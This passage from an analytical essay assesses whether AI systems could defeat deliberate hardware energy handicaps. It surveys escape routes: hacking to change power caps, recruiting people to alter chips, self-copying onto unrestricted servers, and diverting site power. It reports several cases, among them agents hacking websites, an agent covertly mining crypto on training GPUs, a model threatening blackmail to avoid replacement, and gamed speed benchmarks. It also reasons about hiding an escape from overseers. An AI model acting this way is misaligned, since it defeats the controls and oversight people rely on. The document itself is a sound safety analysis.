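| Were unrestricted products on sale? | Yes | Not legally | Yes | Yes |
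| Did the maker gain? | Yes, from both groups | Yes, billions in sales | Only from government orders | Yes, while a law seemed likely |
| How long did it last? | About 15 months | About a year for the A800 | About three years | About 18 years |

The Clipper chip failed even though its limit was fixed in its circuits, because customers could buy something else. The H20 sold well despite its limit because its buyers had no legal alternative. Keeping unrestricted chips off the market probably matters more to a limited chip's commercial success than where engineers put the limit.

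The car agreement held even though anyone could buy a Porsche, because drivers can seldom reach 250 kilometres per hour even in Germany, so the limit made no difference to most buyers. An AI company would notice a tenfold handicap whenever its chips were running. The mining limiter is a closer comparison, because miners ran their cards all day and lost money in proportion to the limit. They got around it in little more than a year.

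Makers complied for as long as it was profitable. Nvidia dropped the mining limiter once it had no commercial use, and the car makers raised their limit when rivals began to embarrass them. A government that relied on a voluntary limit would therefore have to keep the threat of a law credible for decades. It would also have to avoid tightening the rules as soon as makers complied, or they would hesitate to invest in designing limited chips. The United States tightened its rules in this way after Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to comply with them.

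### When the user is an AI

In all of these cases people chose whether to buy the product, and a company choosing chips for its AI would behave much as they did. But an AI that objects to the limit on its own hardware usually has no say in the purchase, and it can't take the chip to a workshop to have it altered. A fixed limit that failed because customers bought something else might still restrict an AI that had no access to other machines.

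If the limit were in software, the AI would be better placed to get around it than Nvidia's customers were. It would have a stronger motive, since it might need computing for everything it was trying to do, while a miner who got around Nvidia's limiter gained only a little more income. It could also keep thousands of copies of itself working on the problem. One researcher found a way past Clipper's several safeguards within a year of its announcement.

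Nvidia and the US government learned quickly that their limits had failed, because miners talked openly about their successes and Blaze sent his paper to the National Security Agency before a newspaper reported on it. But an AI that had escaped a limit would have strong reason to hide this and keep appearing to run slowly.

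## Could an AI remove the limit or work around it?

To remove the limit, an AI on restricted hardware would have to change a setting or get people to change the chip. It could also leave the limit in place and work around it by running on unrestricted machines, using fewer operations, helping design better chips or obtaining more electricity. Protecting the chip against tampering would not prevent these workarounds. No AI is known to have run on a deliberately handicapped chip, so the evidence comes from tests and incidents in which models did something similar to removing or avoiding such a limit.

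### Changing a setting

Some agents (AIs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) already have the administrator rights needed to change a software power cap, because their owners want them to manage the machine. Any other AI would first have to break into the system to get those rights.

Models are good at breaking into easy targets. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to take over a server running a website with one deliberate flaw. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control in all 36 attempts. Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model that runs on one accelerator, did so in 28 of 48. The servers had no intrusion detection and stored login details in places where real websites rarely do. But Air and colleagues also point to Claude Mythos Preview, which found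 flaws in real software without help and escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

AI agents have also broken into real systems. Reports in July 2026 described an experimental OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Moon (2026), citing Reuters, writes in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agent launched the attack from a sandbox it had broken into at Modal, a cloud provider. Lacsina, in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*, adds that it used exposed login details to reach other accounts. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report of at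 least four more incidents that year, in which OpenAI's AI hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to.

An AI that can do this could probably change a power cap on an ordinary server, but it would gain little. In the Erlangen tests, raising an H100's cap from 300 to 700 watts made the chip only about 1.5 times as fast. Removing a tenfold handicap would help the AI far more, but a sensible maker would put the handicap in firmware or circuits. Nobody appears to have published a case of an AI stealing the signing key for an accelerator's firmware or getting past the signature check.

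### Getting people to alter the hardware

Software can't rewire a finished chip. Ma and Forzani also assume that a hostile person who has the chip can't alter its circuits, which is a much bolder assumption because a person can use tools.

How hard a limit is to remove or work around depends on the type of limit. Nobody can turn the large transistors of an old manufacturing process into small ones, but a limit that relies on a single signal or a stored key is more vulnerable. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the ability or the budget to alter it. Tamper-resistant hardware is too expensive for some attackers to alter, but not for all.

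Those budgets could be large. By the earlier estimates, a tenfold handicap would cut a gigawatt site's annual rental income from $12 billion to $1.2 billion, a loss of $27,000 for each of its 400,000 chips. An owner who could restore a chip for less than that would recover the cost within a year.

O'Gara and colleagues report that some of the tools needed to alter a chip are getting cheaper, including microscopes that reveal its design and machines that add or remove material on a finished chip. But modern chips are harder to alter in some ways, because their parts are smaller and they have more layers of wiring. That complexity also makes a hidden change harder for inspectors to find.

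O'Gara and colleagues also warn that designers built today's security components to resist different attackers. In October 2025, after that warning, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. The researchers could then undermine security checks on Nvidia's GPUs that depend on those processors. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which Intel and AMD do not promise to protect against. A government enforcing a limit on an unwilling owner would have to assume that the owner has such access. Key theft is a risk for a licensing system but not for a fixed handicap, which has no key.

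Makers could seal each accelerator in an enclosure that detects an intrusion and disables the chip. But accelerators give off hundreds of watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without leaving a gap for an intruder. False alarms would also be expensive. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every thousand years, a site with 400,000 chips would still lose more than one chip a day.

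Seals that reveal tampering but don't prevent it deter only those who fear discovery. A company subject to inspections would probably fear it, but a government that had openly rejected the limit would not. An AI planning to escape would have to worry about discovery as long as people could switch it off.

The AI would still need to recruit somebody. Later evidence casts doubt on Trazzi and Yampolskiy's 2018 assumption that a human-level AI would not be persuasive enough to do this. In online debates run by Francesco Salvi and colleagues for a 2025 study, GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponents, was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. In a simulation that Anthropic published the same year, Claude Opus 4 usually threatened to reveal a manager's affair to stop the company from replacing it, although the scenario left it few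 other options. Changing an opinion is much easier than getting an engineer to commit a crime, but the AI might not have to persuade anyone if the owner already stood to gain $27,000 a chip.

### Running on unrestricted machines

Millions of unrestricted accelerators are already in use, so an AI could escape a limit by moving to one of them. It would need its weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model), a machine with enough memory, and either the money to rent that machine or the skill to break into it.

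Current models can rent servers. RepliBench, a 2025 test from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides self-copying into 20 families of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models were good at using cloud companies' websites, renting servers of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency, but none could complete every step of copying itself.

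One real case shows how easily an agent can spend its owner's money on computing. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that in May 2026, an agent with access to its owner's Amazon cloud account rented five large servers for a job that needed one costing $5 to $10 a month. It ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours, which Amazon later cut to $1,894. The agent was careless rather than rebellious, and the servers had no accelerators. But at $2 an hour, the upper price Air and colleagues give for an A100, $6,531 would have paid to run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B for over four months.

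An AI could also break into other computers. In the main experiment by Air and colleagues, the model had to take over a second server, copy a complete AI onto it and get the copy to answer a question. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. However, the Claude models were copying a Qwen model, because their own weights were on Anthropic's servers.

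The copies could make further copies. After one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It broke in through a different kind of flaw each time, and nobody intervened.

Air and colleagues had supplied all of these machines, with accelerators and deliberate flaws, and had told the model where to find the next one. They consider the main obstacle outside the experiment to be finding machines with both a suitable accelerator and a flaw the model could exploit. Copying takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour and always found a machine, one copy would become nearly 17 million in a day, approaching the total number of leading AI chips in the world, but the shortage of easy targets would stop the spread long before that.

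Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* presents the experiment more as a preview of AI-powered hacking tools than as a case of AI escaping human control. That seems fair, since the models were following instructions. The difference matters less to a victim, because a criminal could give the same instructions.

The largest models would also have to steal their own weights from a company that guards them, and then find a server with enough accelerators to run them. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that current models are so large that their covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

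Hintze also tested whether a model could reproduce without copying its weights. Five leading models wrote programs that trained tiny language models, which could then reproduce themselves. These tiny models had at most about 1.2 million parameters and did nothing but reproduce. When Hintze had a real model with 600 million parameters teach a successor, the training took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the successor acquired only part of the model's knowledge. A large model that can't access its own weights would therefore need a lot of computation to rebuild itself.

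### Using fewer operations

An AI could work around the limit without altering it by rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chip or by changing the model itself. If these changes let it do the same work with a tenth of the operations, they would offset a tenfold slowdown.

Rewriting the code has produced modest gains. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write many versions of a program and keeps improving the best ones. It made one important routine for training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, but this cut total training time by only 1 per cent. Cancelling a tenfold handicap would take about 230 successive cuts of 1 per cent. Another program it found, for assigning jobs to machines, recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

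Claims of larger speed-ups need checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make GPU code 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the code exploited flaws in the test. One program that scored a 150-fold speed-up was slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged the problem.

Ma and Forzani argue that an AI under their throttle would gain little by rewriting its code, because the standard routines they tested already adapt to the hardware. They would count the throttle as a success if the AI switched to a smaller model, because that model would be less capable. This second argument is good when the throttle starts but weakens over time, because a small model can match a much larger one from a year or so earlier.

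Some improvements don't need a new model. A 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues examined techniques applied after training, such as better prompts and access to tools. Most raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. But many of these techniques make the model do more work for each answer, so they would need more energy on handicapped chips.

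An AI would rarely have to do any of this in secret, because companies already ask their models for faster code and better training methods. The main obstacle is that researchers, human or AI, have to test new methods on the same slow chips. A large change may also require a new training run, which a company would have to approve and pay for.

### Designing better chips

AI already helps to design the chips it runs on. AlphaEvolve suggested removing some unnecessary bits from a multiplication circuit in Google's accelerators. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still worked and added the change to a forthcoming chip. Google has also used an earlier system, AlphaChip, to arrange the parts of several generations of its accelerators, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than existing methods. Both systems contributed to small parts of the work, and no AI is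 known to have designed a complete leading accelerator alone.

The usual reply to worries about an AI designing its own chips is that the chips would still have to be manufactured. Somebody has to make the masks that carry the circuit pattern, print and test the chips, attach the memory and install them in servers. The silicon for a leading chip takes three months or more to make in the factory, even when nothing goes wrong. Even if an AI could finish the design in an afternoon, it would have to wait for all these steps, and people could cancel the order at any stage.

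But people may be glad to supply the factory, the staff and the time, so an AI that wanted better hardware could get it by designing chips well. Every chip company wants more computing per watt, and Google did not need persuading to use a better circuit. In 2025 two of AlphaChip's creators founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to speed up chip design with AI.

A handicap law would prevent this only if it set a fixed minimum number of joules per operation. If it instead required chips to use a multiple of the energy the best design would use, a maker could sell more efficient chips every year and still obey it.

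Using AI in chip design also weakens the assumption that an AI can't change the circuitry. An AI can't change a finished chip, but if it writes part of the next chip's design, it could leave a weakness in the limit, by accident or on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes are hard to find in complex chips. Keeping the limit in a small, separate circuit would help if engineers checked that circuit by hand or with tools the AI had not written.

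Software can rewire one kind of chip, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), at any time, so a new design needs no factory. But around 2006, Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose at the University of Toronto found that FPGAs used roughly 12 to 14 times as much power as custom chips for the same basic logic. Newer FPGAs include ready-made arithmetic circuits and are more efficient, but moving an AI from handicapped accelerators to FPGAs would probably save little energy.

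### Obtaining more electricity

An AI would gain little from more electricity without more chips, because a ceiling or throttle limits each chip however much power is available. Cooling limits a handicapped chip in the same way.

An AI can't build a power station or sign for a grid connection in its own name. It could earn or steal money and rent servers, which come with electricity, but then a shortage of machines would limit it more than a shortage of power. To set up a new site, it would need people to find land, install transformers and wait for the utility to connect it, which can take years. Companies are already building such sites, and an AI could wait for them to finish.

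An AI could also take a larger share of the power already available at its site. If it used 1 per cent of a gigawatt site's power, it could cancel a tenfold handicap by raising its share to 10 per cent. An AI that decided which jobs ran on the site's chips might do this without the site drawing any more power from the grid.

Something like this has happened by accident. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME, which learned by carrying out tasks in sandboxes. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, security alerts kept appearing during training. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a misconfigured firewall, but the alerts coincided with times when the agent was running code. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted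 GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts contained no instruction to do this, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), and the team later tightened the restrictions on the agent.

### Does scarcity give an AI a reason to seek energy?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more resources. Whether a handicap would strengthen its motive to acquire them depends on the goal.

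An AI that has to finish a fixed amount of work by a deadline may have all the energy it needs on ordinary chips. If its chips use ten times as much energy for the same work, it has a new reason to look for more energy.

An AI with an open-ended goal behaves differently. Suppose the value it gets from energy E under a handicap k is

V = √(E / k)

An extra unit of energy then adds about 1 / (2√(kE)). Raising k from 1 to 10 cuts this to 32 per cent of its former value, because each joule powers less computing. The AI still gains from more energy, but it gains less from a given amount. However, either AI always gains from removing the handicap if it can use the extra speed.

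Experiments on scarcity mostly use simulated energy. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a grid world where every move used energy and an agent died when its energy ran out. In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The two Claude models never attacked, and one of them shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent.

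That drop suggests the model was responding to the story in the prompt at least as much as to any lasting drive to survive. The samples look small, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, as six trials would produce. The list of permitted actions also included attacking.

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, found less aggression when they tied energy directly to computation. Five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, lost energy for every token they produced and gained it by answering exam questions. At the standard rate, 1,000 tokens used 30 units of energy for the smallest models and 45 for the largest, while a correct answer added between 200 and 800. The prompts told the agents to stay active and to maximise their own energy or the group's. The agents rarely chose sabotage when it was available, though some gave the others self-serving advice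 when they were competing. Agents working for the group sometimes gave away so much energy that they shut themselves down. Halving the number of jobs did not hurt every agent, and the smaller ones coped unexpectedly well.

*Metabolic Self-Organization*, a 2026 preprint by Li, tested a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a finite energy budget. Each token reduced the budget by an amount based on variational free energy, a statistical measure of how poorly a model's predictions match its input. Li also fed information about the model's internal state back into its input. With this feedback, the model lasted more than 31 steps before its energy ran out, compared with about 20 without it. When Li removed the feedback, the model collapsed within 13 steps.

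Li then disturbed the model with random noise. It lasted 20.5 steps on average when the noise drifted gradually and 8.6 when each disturbance was unrelated to the last. Feedback also made the model almost equally frugal at every energy level, and the slope relating free energy to the reserve fell from 0.0043 to 0.0004. Li concludes that the threat of running out of energy can produce a boundary between self and surroundings, and a form of agency.

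The results support only the claim that a model can make a budget last longer when its input contains information about the budget. The energy was a number in a program, and the model was tiny by current standards and ran for a few dozen steps. Li measured how long the model lasted, which doesn't show whether it would seek a larger budget. The model's steady frugality also looks unlike hunger, since a hungry animal changes its behaviour as its reserves fall.

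The position paper *AGI Needs Hunger* argues that AI will need an energy shortage of its own, or "artificial hunger", to develop real agency. If that is right, making energy scarce could help create the motive that a safety limit is supposed to contain. But the agents in the experiments received information about their energy, and a handicap in a chip doesn't by itself give a model any. A model on a wasteful chip could detect the handicap only if it had access to a clock, a meter or a bill. Designers could leave these out for a chatbot, but an agent that manages a budget needs them.

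Spontaneous attempts at self-copying remain uncommon. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI has seen none in its evaluations. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and controlled a group of servers. ROME took extra computing capacity without any reported shortage, so scarcity is not the only cause.

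### Which routes would matter first?

A limit in ordinary software would probably fail first, possibly as soon as someone relied on it. Models already take control of poorly secured servers, and some agents start with the permissions needed to remove such a limit. Signed firmware should last longer, but until someone has searched it thoroughly for flaws, nobody can say how long.

An AI could also get around the limit by moving to unrestricted machines, which would be plentiful from the first day. Small downloadable models can already copy themselves onto unprotected servers. The largest models would take longer because they would first have to obtain their own weights. If AI hacking skill keeps improving at the past year's pace, a lack of skill may soon stop being the main obstacle. The remaining obstacles would be the security around the weights and the shortage of suitable servers.

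Based on the earlier estimates of software progress, more efficient computation would cancel a tenfold handicap in about one to two years. This is the most certain of the six ways around the limit, because it doesn't require an AI to disobey anyone and people would pursue it even if no AI did.

Getting extra electricity would usually take longer, since new sites need equipment and a grid connection. An agent that controlled how a data centre divided its power could act much sooner, but only within that site.

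Altering the hardware ranks fifth. A few specialists might be able to alter one chip within months, but an owner would need an industrial process to alter 400,000 chips, and a single informant could expose the operation. Moving to unrestricted chips would be easier as long as enough of them remained.

Better chips would probably be the last improvement to arrive, because a new accelerator takes two to four years to reach mass production and AI can shorten only part of that time. They could also have the largest effect, since current kinds of chip may still have room to become about 200 times more efficient.
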